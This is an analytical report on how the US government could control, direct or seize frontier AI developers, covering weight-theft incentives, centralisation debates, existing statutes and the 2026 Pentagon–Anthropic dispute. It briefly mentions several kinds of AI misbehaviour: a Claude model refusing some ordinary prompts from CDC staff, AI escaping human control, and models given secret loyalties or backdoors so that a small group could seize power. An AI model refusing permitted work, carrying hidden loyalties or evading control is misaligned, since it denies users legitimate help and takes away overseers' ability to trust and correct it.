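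Suppose, with invented numbers, that a theft would cost the firm $5 billion and everyone else in the country $50 billion. A security programme that costs $400 million a year would lower the yearly chance of theft by five percentage points. The firm turns it down because the programme is worth only $250 million a year to the firm, although it is worth $2.75 billion a year to the country as a whole. Competition makes the firm more likely to refuse, because it could lose its lead if the programme delays a new model by a month.

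Uneven security across the industry is at least consistent with this account. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says some developers have committed to guarding weights against crime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public commitment. It adds that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) predicts that foreign states will probably steal frontier weights unless the government requires or helps with security. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to frontier AI development, so they have little faith in either private or state-led racing.

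*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), which covers role-playing exercises about the AI race, lists the theft of weights or algorithmic secrets among the most common events in every game. Players who had neglected security often found out too late. The games are weak evidence about how often spies succeed, but they suggest that people under competitive pressure put security off.

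Rivalry can also help protect a country's lead, because firms that fear each other stop publishing, which keeps some know-how from foreign readers. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* reports that by 2023 frontier developers were reluctant to reveal even basic details of their models, and improvements spread mainly through employees who changed jobs. But every engineer who moves from one American firm to another can add one more company from which a spy could steal the same secret.

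### One Western project or several

Centralisation, which means combining a country's frontier developers into one project, would seem to solve several of these problems at once, because a single project has no domestic rival to race and only one set of weights to guard. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a Forethought research note by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, examines whether it would. AGI (artificial general intelligence) roughly means AI that can do almost any mental work a person can.

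It is uncertain whether combining several companies' work into a single project would speed up AI development. Pooling their computing power should help, but a single project would probably have more bureaucracy and fewer competing ideas. China might also try to slow it down, for instance by blockading Taiwan.

Merging American AI companies into one government project would stop them racing each other, though teams inside the project could still compete, and regulation might have restrained the companies without a merger. The merger would also remove some good effects of competition, because rival companies scrutinise each other's models and publish safety research to look more responsible than one another. A larger American lead would give Washington more time to slow down at a dangerous moment. But China might centralise in response, and a government that had created the project to beat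 China would find it politically harder to pause.

Forethought accepts that one well-funded project would probably be harder to steal from, but China would have more reason to try, and might try earlier. The project might also be very large, and while some security weaknesses grow with the number of companies, others grow with the number of employees and buildings. So centralisation seems more likely to keep models away from criminals and weak states than from China, the country that matters for the national lead.

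Hadshar and Davidson worry most that a single AI project would concentrate power. Fewer people would have both the expertise and the incentive to expose abuses. The project would have less reason to sell its best AI to the public and would be closely tied to the president. In the worst case, a small group could give the AI secret loyalties and use it to seize the government. Lawmakers could write limits on the project's power, but its leaders might ignore them once they were powerful enough. A company with rivals, by contrast, has to keep selling good products to survive.

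They tentatively conclude that centralisation is "probably net bad" because of this last risk, but stress how unsure they are. They think the difference between a good single project and a bad one is much larger than the average difference between having one project and having several. They also reject the claim that a merger is inevitable. For example, if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can split the revenue and both survive. To stop one firm from dominating the market, the state could make it sell its competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computing power as its best model.

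Barnett and Scher give more weight to the benefits of centralisation. They think it could speed up an American project and extend its lead, and that a later halt would involve fewer developers. Yet they rate the risks of war and lasting authoritarian rule as high under a national project and medium under light regulation, and they consider both paths unacceptably dangerous. The two analyses disagree more about whether losing control of AI is a greater danger than people seizing power than about what centralisation would do.

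### Objections from readers

When the analysis appeared online, one reader thought it had missed the main point, which was that centralisation would slow AI progress enormously. This reader compared it with nuclear fusion, where progress slowed once most of the funding went to a few large machines, although another reader blamed that slowdown on the materials of the time. Davidson and Hadshar had treated bureaucracy only as a threat to the lead over China. They accepted that a slowdown could also buy time for safety research, but one of them objected that bureaucracy slows everything, including competent safety work.

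A reader argued that several projects are only as secure as the weakest one, and that more projects mean more people who could leak information or spy. The reply was that each project needs only to be secure enough, and that the US government could probably bring between two and five projects up to the second-highest of five commonly used security levels, and perhaps the highest. According to the reply, a merger would probably not mean fewer people, since three laboratories with 100 employees each might become one project with 1,000.

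The weakest-link objection still seems strong. If the government secured only four of five firms and the fifth stayed close to the frontier, a thief could get most of the country's lead by stealing from the fifth.

Another reader pointed out that the worry about human power grabs matters only if people stay in control of the AI, and that the paper did not model the case in which they lose it. The reply was that even someone who expects AI to escape control should hesitate to support a merger, because it might intensify the race with China and because separate projects would allow several attempts at building AI that does what people want.

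Another reader, who had been drafting a very similar analysis, stopped weighing the benefits of a national project because they worried about whom the president would put in charge. That worry applies to public ownership in general.

### The case for public ownership

In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Senator Bernie Sanders proposes a one-time 50 percent tax on the largest AI companies, payable in stock. The government would get voting shares and equal representation on each board. The board seats matter because ordinary stock alone gives no control at Anthropic.

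Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, would wait for the companies to fail before nationalizing them. They would turn the research side into national laboratories under Congress and run the data centres like public utilities. One advantage they see is that the laboratories would no longer spend heavily on training rival models of the same kind.

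The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, wants the state to take over the AI companies and pay their owners nothing. *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, an earlier essay in Ackerman's newsletter Forever Wars, recalls that Altman has compared AI to the atomic bomb and that investors call it essential to national security. Ackerman argues that if they are right, a few billionaires control something the state depends on, and voters can't remove them. If they are wrong and the companies collapse, the companies will ask for public money, and the government can demand control in return. Ackerman's preferred legal tool is the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law on industrial supply.

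Some people in the industry agree with parts of this. Altman has mused that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*.

The incentive gap is an argument for public ownership that Ackerman doesn't make. A government that owned the developers would pay for their security and also answer for the national loss from a leak, so it would have a reason to buy the $400 million programme that the private firm turned down. But governments neglect security too, and public ownership wouldn't make engineers stay. Ackerman's plan also relies on the president and the Pentagon to take power away from an oligarchy. That requires a lot of trust in the part of the government that voters and courts find hardest to supervise.

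### The case against state control

Adam Thierer makes the opposing case in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He argues that nobody knows in advance which technical approach will work, so a country does best when many firms try different ones and the failures go out of business. Officials who own part of the industry have to choose which firms and methods to support. Companies then put their effort into pleasing those officials, who come to protect the companies they are responsible for.

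Thierer's main historical example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airline routes and prices. President Carter appointed the economist Alfred Kahn to deal with the board's problems, but Kahn concluded that the airlines' influence over it was too entrenched to fix and helped abolish the board. More recently, the Trump administration used its special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. A government with similar influence over an AI company could keep a failing project alive for political reasons, which would shrink the national lead.

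AI differs from steel most in its effect on speech. Millions of people get information from AI models, and a government that owned the models could influence what they say about it. Competing private models give people other sources. This argument is hard to rebut because it holds even if the state laboratory is technically excellent.

The argument from competition is weaker at the frontier than in the wider software industry because three firms lead in the United States and the cost of training keeps most newcomers out. The R Street Institute essay also treats a small government shareholding and a full takeover as versions of the same mistake, although a 5 percent stake without a board seat would give officials little say over research. The essay does not discuss theft. Thierer accepts taxes and rules that apply to every company, and a security standard for all frontier developers could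 be such a rule. It would narrow the incentive gap and leave the firms privately owned, but it would give a president no new power to hand their models to anyone.

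## What US law lets the government do with private AI

Without a new law, a president who wanted to use the American AI lead would have to rely on older ones, most of which Congress wrote with steel, weapons, patents and foreign money in mind. These laws give the president a good deal of power to block access to a model, but much less to make a company build something or give it away.

### The Defense Production Act

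The Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA) is the closest thing in US law to a general power to give companies orders. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes its three remaining titles: Title I covers government orders, Title III covers financial help for industry, and Title VII contains definitions and several smaller powers.

Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the president make a company perform a government contract ahead of its other contracts if national defence calls for it. If the Navy and a hospital chain wanted the same Claude capacity, for example, the president could require Anthropic to serve the Navy first. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, calls this power the act's workhorse. Agencies use it regularly, including for software, and its legality is well established.

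Title I also lets the president make a company accept a contract, and allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he thinks necessary. The government used the allocation power to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court whose work Rozenshtein draws on, found that presidents have barely used it since. Its limits are therefore largely untested.

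For AI, the main dispute is whether these powers cover only products that a company already sells. In February 2026, the Pentagon wanted a model from Anthropic without the company's ban on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. In such a dispute, the government can argue that the weights stay the same and only the terms of sale change. The developer can reply that the restrictions are part of its service and that it doesn't sell an unrestricted version to anyone. Commerce Department regulations let a company refuse an order for something it doesn't supply, unless the department directs otherwise. Rozenshtein thinks the broad wording of the allocation power arguably favours the government, though neither side is certain to win.

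An order to retrain the model would be harder to defend, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. The government could point out that the act's definition of "services" includes developing a critical technology item. But courts are wary when an agency claims vast power from unclear wording, and a developer could argue that forced retraining violates its freedom of speech. In 2016, a judge refused to make Apple help the FBI unlock an iPhone, but the FBI was relying on a much vaguer law than the DPA, so the government would start from a stronger position under the DPA.

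Refusing a DPA order is a crime, so a developer would probably comply under protest and ask a court to suspend the order within days. Many disputes would never reach court, because a company that can't predict how a judge would rule may give in to the mere threat of an order.

Title VII of the Defense Production Act lets the government demand information from companies. President Biden used it in 2023 to make AI developers report on their training runs, safety tests and model weights, and President Trump later rescinded the order. Title VII also lets officials inspect records and property, which makes it the best existing legal basis for forcing a company to let them examine an unreleased model. Officials must generally keep what they learn confidential if the company asks them to.

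The Defense Production Act's definition of national defence includes military assistance to foreign nations, and Commerce's rules already let allied governments request priority for American military supplies. Washington could therefore probably give an allied defence ministry priority over other customers for a model that the developer already sells. No other existing law comes as close to letting the government hand a private firm's lead to an ally. But the ally would only get to use the model, and the weights would stay on the company's servers.

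#### Money, and the meaning of national defence

Title III of the Defense Production Act lets the government lend money to companies, subsidise them or promise to buy their products. Purchases and subsidies above $50 million for a single industrial shortfall normally need an act of Congress, although the president can waive that requirement in a declared emergency. A $50 million subsidy wouldn't give the government much influence over Anthropic, whose revenue was running at $47 billion a year in May 2026, or about $50 million every nine hours.

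Presidents have wide freedom to decide what counts as national defence. In October 2026 the Energy Department announced $42 million of Defense Production Act money for a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York and up to $50 million for power lines in Virginia and West Virginia, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026). In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) argues that presidents of both parties have turned a wartime law into an all-purpose economic tool. If these power lines are essential to national defence, frontier AI surely is too. But companies willingly accept subsidies, so these projects are weak evidence of how a court would treat an order that a company opposed.

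#### Whether the act is in force

Most of the DPA expires unless Congress renews it. It lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991 and again in October and November 2025, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. A spending law moved the next expiry date from 30 September 2026 to 11 December (Congressional Record, 2026). The law took effect when the president signed it on 2 September, according to *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11* (Smith, 2026). The DPA was in force on 5 December 2026, six days before the new expiry date.

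A House bill would renew the act until September 2031 and limit Title I priority orders to a declared national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency. A House committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April, but the Congressional Research Service found no matching Senate bill as of August. The limit might not restrain a president much, because presidents can declare national emergencies themselves.

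### Export controls

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 has no expiry date. It lets the Commerce Department decide, on grounds of national security or foreign policy, which goods, software and technical knowledge need a licence to leave the country. Commerce can refuse the licence, and a wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison.

Sharing controlled knowledge with a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, which lawyers call a deemed export. If Anthropic let a Canadian engineer in San Francisco read controlled training code, the law would treat this as an export to Canada, unless the engineer had US permanent residence or refugee status.

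Commerce can also restrict one company at a time by sending it a private "is-informed" letter. The letter requires the company to get a licence for a particular product, destination or customer because Commerce sees an unacceptable risk of misuse or diversion. It takes effect at once, without public notice or comment. Nvidia received one in 2022 about shipping its best AI chips to China. Congress has exempted most export decisions from the ordinary rules on court review, so a company challenging a letter has to rely mainly on constitutional arguments.

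These powers have gaps. The export rules generally exempt published software and technology, so they do little to control an open-weight model once its weights are published. The law on remote use is also unclear. Under Commerce's older guidance on cloud computing, a foreign customer who only uses software on an American server hasn't received an export of that software. Yet the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) quotes the June 2026 order as covering access by "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States". Commerce lifted the order 18 days later, before any court had to decide whether a model's answer to a foreign user counts as an export.

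A licence also permits a transfer without requiring it. If Commerce approved the transfer of Claude's weights to Japan, Anthropic could still decline to send them.

### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) applies once a president declares a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad. The president can then block, regulate or compel dealings in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. In practice this means freezing accounts, banning payments and stopping sales.

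Foreign shareholders such as SoftBank and TSMC have an interest in the leading developers. Courts have read "any interest" broadly, but they seem unlikely to let a president control all of an American company's property just because a foreign investor holds a minority of its stock.

Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a president can confiscate property only during armed hostilities or after a foreign attack, and only if it belongs to foreigners involved in the fighting or attack. The act also exempts information and informational materials, which was one reason judges blocked Trump's orders against TikTok in 2020. A developer could argue that this exemption covers a model's answers, and perhaps its weights. More recently, the Supreme Court struck down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs, which relied on IEEPA. That ruling is of limited help to AI companies, because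 Congress wrote the act to let presidents block foreign transactions.

### Whether the companies could leave

Export controls and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) together probably keep frontier developers in the United States. *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that a company unhappy enough with Washington to want to leave would have to move its chips, staff, money and know-how to escape American control. The government could obstruct this without a vote in Congress. Moving AI chips abroad is an export even if the company keeps them, so the Commerce Department could refuse permission. The president could use IEEPA to freeze the company's funds and block its foreign contracts.

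The company couldn't leave quietly either. It would need to move millions of chips and hundreds or thousands of employees, whereas smugglers often move chips in batches of a few thousand. It might abandon its American assets and start again, but Redwood Research expects that it would then lose its competitive position unless it was already extremely far ahead. Chip manufacturers depend on American equipment and software, and nearly every major bank wants to do business in the United States, so the US government could pressure both to refuse to deal with the company. The evidence on data centres is the weakest part of this argument, because Redwood Research believes that most of the computing power is in the United States but found no good estimates for each company.

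The argument works better for companies than for people. An American engineer can quit and take a job in Paris, as long as they don't take controlled files or secrets with them. Redwood Research thinks people who left would probably not remember enough to compete with their old companies. That may be true of a few engineers, but a large group with a rich foreign backer could take much of a developer's research experience abroad. DeepMind's headquarters is already in London. The US government could cut that office off from American chips and servers, but it couldn't order the researchers to move to California.

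If the companies can't leave, they also can't use the threat of leaving in negotiations. Redwood Research notes that AI companies have made this threat before to try to prevent regulation.

### The government as a customer

The government can set contract terms when it buys AI. According to Rozenshtein, the Pentagon directed in January 2026 that all its AI contracts allow "any lawful use" within 180 days. A developer can refuse the clause if it is willing to lose the business. The Pentagon's July 2025 contracts were worth up to $200 million per developer, which is less than half a percent of Anthropic's annualized revenue in May 2026.

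Under the normal contract rules, a company keeps ownership of software, such as an AI model, that it developed with its own money, and the government gets a licence to use it. Contracts could still help a president share the lead with allies. The Pentagon already buys weapons from American companies and sells them to allies, and it could do the same with a model if the developer agreed to a licence that allowed resale.

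The government can exclude a supplier under two supply-chain risk statutes. Section 3252 of Title 10 covers the Pentagon's national security systems, and section 4713 of Title 41 covers information technology purchases by agencies more generally. Both address the risk that an adversary could sabotage a product or spy through it. A designation applies only to government work, so it doesn't stop the company from selling to the public. The limits of these powers are in dispute. According to the Congressional Research Service, courts struck down Anthropic's designation under section 3252 and upheld the one under section 4713.

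### Secrecy orders

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government order an inventor to keep an invention secret if publishing it would harm national security. Each order lasts up to a year, and officials can renew it. The inventor can claim compensation, but an inventor who disobeys can lose the patent rights and go to prison. The Act's main limitation for AI is that the process normally begins with a patent application. Developers keep their most valuable training methods secret, so they have little reason to apply for patents on them.

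Officials can ordinarily classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, or that others produce for it. The Atomic Energy Act makes an exception for nuclear weapons designs, which are secret from the moment anyone thinks of them. Congress has passed no such law for AI, so a developer may generally publish its own discoveries unless another rule prohibits it.

### Foreign investors and government shares

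The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign takeovers of American companies and some smaller investments in sensitive technology. The president can block or undo a deal that threatens national security. This power is part of the Defense Production Act but doesn't expire with the rest of it (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2025). If SoftBank wanted to double its holding in OpenAI and get a board seat, the government could probably block the deal or require security measures as a condition of allowing it.

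Such a demand can give the government powers that no statute grants directly. The government obtained its special stake in U.S. Steel this way in 2025, when the Japanese company Nippon Steel needed approval to buy the firm. But this kind of bargain requires a foreign buyer, so the government could not make one if an American pension fund bought Anthropic's stock.

The government can also buy shares by agreement. It now has stakes in 40 companies, according to *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State* (Klaassen, 2026). The programme began in August 2025, when the government bought 9.9 percent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, much of which came from grants it had already promised the company. The Intel agreement gives the government no board seat and commits it to vote with the board on most matters, so the deal fits poorly with Klaassen's view that these purchases are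 bids for control.

A stake in a frontier developer would cost much more. Buying 9.9 percent of Anthropic at its November share price would cost about $149 billion, while the Pentagon's entire DPA budget request for the 2027 fiscal year is $30.4 billion. Unlike Intel, Anthropic also had no large unpaid federal grants that the government could convert into shares.

Congress has started to set terms for such deals. The House bill to renew the DPA includes rules on buying shares. *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies* (Williams, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a Senate defence panel proposed an oversight board, regular briefings and limits on the Pentagon's stakes. These measures deal with how officials invest and wouldn't oblige an unwilling company to sell a stake.

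### Seizing a company or its model

In 1952 President Truman ordered the government to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that he lacked the authority. Five years earlier, Congress had considered giving presidents such a power and decided against it. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in a separate opinion that a president's power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress.

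A president who seized a frontier developer by order would face the same objection. The original DPA included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953. One old seizure power survives in the Military Selective Service Act, which lets a president order articles or materials that Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces, and take over the plant of a company that refuses. That power suits a shell factory much better than a language model with millions of civilian users, so Redwood Research is probably right that nationalising a frontier developer would take an act of Congress.

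Congress could pass a law authorizing the government to take a firm's AI by eminent domain, the state's power to take private property for public use whether or not the owner wants to sell. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation, which usually means what a willing buyer would have paid a willing seller on the day of the taking. Courts accept almost any public purpose, so the main dispute would be over the price.

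#### Trade secrets as property

The same rule probably covers model weights and algorithmic secrets. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the chemical company Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency secret test data to get its pesticides approved. The agency could use the data to assess competitors' products and disclose some of it to the public. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment and that disclosing them can be a taking, because a secret loses its value to its owner once it is public.

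Whether Monsanto could claim compensation depended on what the government had promised when the company submitted its data. From 1972 to 1978, the law guaranteed confidentiality for trade secrets, so Monsanto could seek compensation if the agency misused data from those years. The law then changed to explain in advance how the agency would use new data, and Monsanto had no claim over data it submitted on those terms.

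Congress could try to obtain model weights more cheaply than by expropriating them. It could require a licence to sell frontier models and demand a copy of the weights in return. A developer that applied would arguably have given up its secrets voluntarily. But the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), in which the government wanted raisin growers to surrender part of their crop if they sold the rest. The court considered selling raisins an ordinary activity, unlike selling dangerous pesticides, and required compensation. The outcome for AI might depend on which of the two judges thought selling a frontier model more closely resembled.

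The law gives stronger protection to secrets that a developer has shown to government testers under a promise of confidentiality. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose them without legal authority. If the testers' agency gave those secrets to an ally anyway, the developer would have a good claim for compensation.

#### What the government would owe

Buying Anthropic outright at its November share price would cost $1.5 trillion. In February the company was valued at $380 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026). If Congress had debated a takeover from February to November, the delay would have added about $1.1 trillion to the price. If the government took only the two controlling shares, as Porcaro imagines, a court would have to decide the value of control that carries no claim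 to profits.

Taking a copy of one model should cost the government far less than taking the company. Suppose that giving a model's weights to an ally cost Anthropic 5 percent of its sales for six months, until a better model replaced it. At a revenue rate of $47 billion a year, Anthropic would lose about $1.2 billion in sales and a smaller amount in profit. The loss could be many times larger if the weights then leaked from the ally to the whole world. The 5 percent is invented, but the example suggests that a government could afford to share one model.

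The government also does not always have to pay before it takes property. In *Monsanto*, the court refused to block the agency's use of the data because the company could sue for compensation afterwards. If Congress authorised a seizure, the cost might therefore not delay it, and taxpayers could pay for it years later.

#### What a seizure would miss

If the government took over Anthropic, it couldn't force the company's researchers to keep working, because the Thirteenth Amendment bans involuntary servitude. They could resign, and California law generally lets them join a competitor the next day. The Defense Production Act provides for a reserve of industry executives whom the government can call into service, but they have to volunteer.

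If the government took over an AI company, it would get the company's documents and code, and a law could require the company to hand over its records of failed experiments. But the government would need the researchers' judgement to use them. If it seized the weights and lost most of the staff, its model would soon be outdated. Computing power is easier to secure, because the Defense Production Act's allocation power explicitly covers facilities and services. The government might be able to reserve half of a data centre for a national project, but it would still need people who knew what to train there.

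### How the laws compare with the five powers

The next table sets the laws against the five powers. The last row shows what a new law could add.

| Legal basis | See it | Stop its use | Direct it | Own it | Hand it over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPA, Title I | No | Can delay other customers | Existing products; disputed for new ones | No | Perhaps priority service for an ally |
| DPA, Title VII | Yes | No | No | No | No |
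| Export controls | Through licence applications | For foreigners and transfers abroad | Through licence conditions | No | Can only permit |
| IEEPA | Some records | For foreign-linked dealings | Narrowly | Some foreign property, in hostilities | Can only permit |
| Supply-chain risk statutes | No | In government work | No | No | No |
| Invention Secrecy Act | Patent applications | Publication of the invention | No | No | No |
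| CFIUS | Companies in a foreign deal | The foreign deal | As a condition of approval | As a condition of approval | No |
| Procurement | By contract | The government's own use | By contract | Rarely | By contract |
| Buying shares | Depends on the terms | Rarely | Rarely | If the owners sell | No |
| New law with compensation | Yes | Yes | Yes, except the staff | Yes | Weights and records |

US law clearly gives the government more power to stop a private AI company from doing something than to direct its work or hand over its technology. Export controls, IEEPA, the supply-chain statutes, secrecy orders and CFIUS each let the government prohibit certain actions without the company's agreement. Only Title I of the DPA gives it a broad power to demand work from an American company, and that power is doubtful when the work differs from what the company already sells. No law clearly lets a president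 send a private company's model weights to another government against the company's wishes.

The imbalance has a practical cause as well as a legal one. A company can obey a ban by doing nothing, and officials can check fairly easily whether it has complied. Carrying out an order to build a better model, or to make one work in a foreign ministry, takes skill and goodwill from people who may object to the order. If the work failed, officials would struggle to tell whether the team had held back or had just been unlucky.

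Nearly all of the government's power to stop private AI work depends on a foreign connection, a government purchase or a patent application. No statute in the table plainly lets a president forbid an American company to train a model or sell it to other Americans. Even the June 2026 order covered only foreign nationals.

A government can also use its powers to bargain. The Commerce Department could offer a developer an export licence in return for early access to its next model, and the developer would lose little by agreeing. The same offer would be less likely to secure the model's weights, because the developer might give up foreign customers rather than hand over its most important secret.

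### The prediction of soft nationalization

In 2024 a group of AI governance researchers predicted that the US government would gain control of frontier AI through many partial measures and would take full ownership only as a last resort. They called this process soft nationalization. Others at the time expected a central government project like the Manhattan Project. The researchers thought this unlikely because the companies were too large and too closely tied to the rest of the economy, and because American politicians believed that private competition had produced the country's lead.

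The researchers listed 13 groups of measures, from mild to severe. The government might begin by asking for reports on training runs and a list of major customers. Later it might station officials permanently inside the laboratories, as it does at nuclear power plants, or require approval for each large training run. In the more severe versions, it would appoint directors and executives. The researchers expected the government to combine these measures as worries about national security grew, until it was hard to tell regulation from nationalization.

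Existing law supports part of this prediction of soft nationalization. The president could already order officials to demand reports, restrict foreign customers and write tougher contracts. The government would probably need a new statute or the companies' consent to approve training runs or appoint a company's executives.

The prediction is hard to disprove, since almost any new rule counts as a step towards it. Its clearest testable claim is that government control will keep growing, and the record so far is mixed. Biden's reporting rules and the export order of June 2026 both extended the government's reach, but Trump cancelled the reporting rules after about 15 months, and the export order lasted less than three weeks.

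## What happened when Washington used its powers, 2023 to 2026

Washington's first attempt to find out what frontier developers were building was a reporting requirement. In October 2023 President Biden issued an order under the Defense Production Act (DPA) demanding information from any company that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, which was more than any known model had needed at the time. The Commerce Department proposed in September 2024 to collect the reports every three months, but it hadn't finished the rule when President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. A later president could restore the requirement just as easily with a new order while the DPA remains in force.

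### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for top-secret work. From March 2025, national security users had their own version of the model, Claude Gov. They could use it to analyse foreign intelligence and for offensive hacking, but Anthropic's terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision.

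These two limits were only promises in a contract. Anthropic couldn't see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, and it had no technical way to enforce the terms.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on a new AI platform, GenAI.mil. It told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, then spent three months exchanging emails and draft wording with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering.

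Amodei based his argument mostly on what Claude could and couldn't do. He said it wasn't reliable enough to run a weapon, given the harm a mistake could do. He also said that if an official used it for surveillance, it might collect more about Americans than the official intended, and that Congress had written the surveillance laws before AI made such searches possible. He offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

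On 24 February 2026 Amodei met Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's worries understandable, but said that the Pentagon had many other suppliers and that none of them would ever hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or he might instead use the DPA to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

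These threats contradict each other, because a supply-chain risk is a company the military must keep out of its systems, while a DPA order is for a company whose products the military needs. Hegseth never issued the DPA order, so the dispute produced no ruling on whether the act can override a developer's terms of use.

#### The ban

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon what it asked for. The next day, President Trump used Truth Social to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Pentagon and some other agencies would have six months to phase it out. Trump threatened the company with civil and criminal consequences if it was unhelpful during that time.

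A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was having Anthropic designated a supply-chain risk and that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Anthropic rents much of its computing power from Amazon and Google, which both sell cloud services to the Pentagon. Taken literally, the ban could have cut Anthropic off from that computing power.

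The Treasury, the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security were among the agencies that obeyed by ending their use of Claude, most of them within days. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a pending request to use it.

Afterwards, Michael wrote a four-page memo on the risk, dated 2 March, and Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March under two statutes. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received notice of the designation, Michael sent Amodei revised contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

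The government had barely used these statutes before. Lawfare found one earlier publicly reported case, from September 2025. As of September 2026, Anthropic was the only American company to have received such a designation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. (The Trump administration calls the Pentagon the Department of War.)

#### What the government said it feared

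Michael wrote in his memo that the Pentagon would have to "operate a black box controlled by a hostile party". He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. He also warned that the model might contain hidden biases and backdoors, or get worse as Anthropic fed it new data.

Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, found that much of this was wrong on the technical facts. Anthropic can't reach, alter or shut down a model it has delivered, and a delivered model doesn't change by itself. To update Claude, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test before they use it. The government submitted nothing to rebut this. By late March 2026 Michael had stopped mentioning a remote shutdown, and the government's lawyers argued instead that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version.

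The Pentagon also complained in the memo that Anthropic wanted an approval role in military operations. Michael later explained that this referred to a December 2025 meeting where the company's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a limit. Anthropic presumably meant to offer flexibility, but an officer who has to phone the company during an attack isn't fully in command. This seems to be the Pentagon's most reasonable complaint.

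The government's case relied more and more on the question of trust. At a hearing in Washington on 19 May, its lawyer Sharon Swingle spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines" and an "increasingly hostile posture" in the negotiations, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). On this reasoning, a company that had already refused two uses might refuse a third once the military depended on it more.

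Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, makes a similar case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the Pentagon and turn down its business, but objects to a supplier that takes the business and keeps control over lawful military uses of a system the military can't do without.

Claude could refuse a request during a battle without Anthropic intending it or intervening, because developers train their models to refuse some requests and those refusals are part of the weights. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. However, the government conceded in court that Claude is no riskier in this respect than any other AI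 model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. The risk is therefore a better reason to test every supplier's models than to ban one supplier.

#### Two courts and two answers

Anthropic sued in both California and Washington on 9 March because Hegseth had used two laws that must be challenged in different courts. Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August.

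Lin held that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, violating the First Amendment, and had denied it a hearing beforehand, violating the Fifth. The evidence of retaliation was unusually direct. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The same two restrictions had been in force for two years while officials praised the product and gave the company security clearances. The government punished Anthropic one day after Amodei's public refusal, and officials kept negotiating with the company while calling it a threat.

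The designation also failed under the statute it relied on, section 3252, which covers the risk that an adversary might sabotage a system. Hegseth had skipped steps the law requires, and the statute did not let him bar military contractors from dealing with Anthropic on unrelated work.

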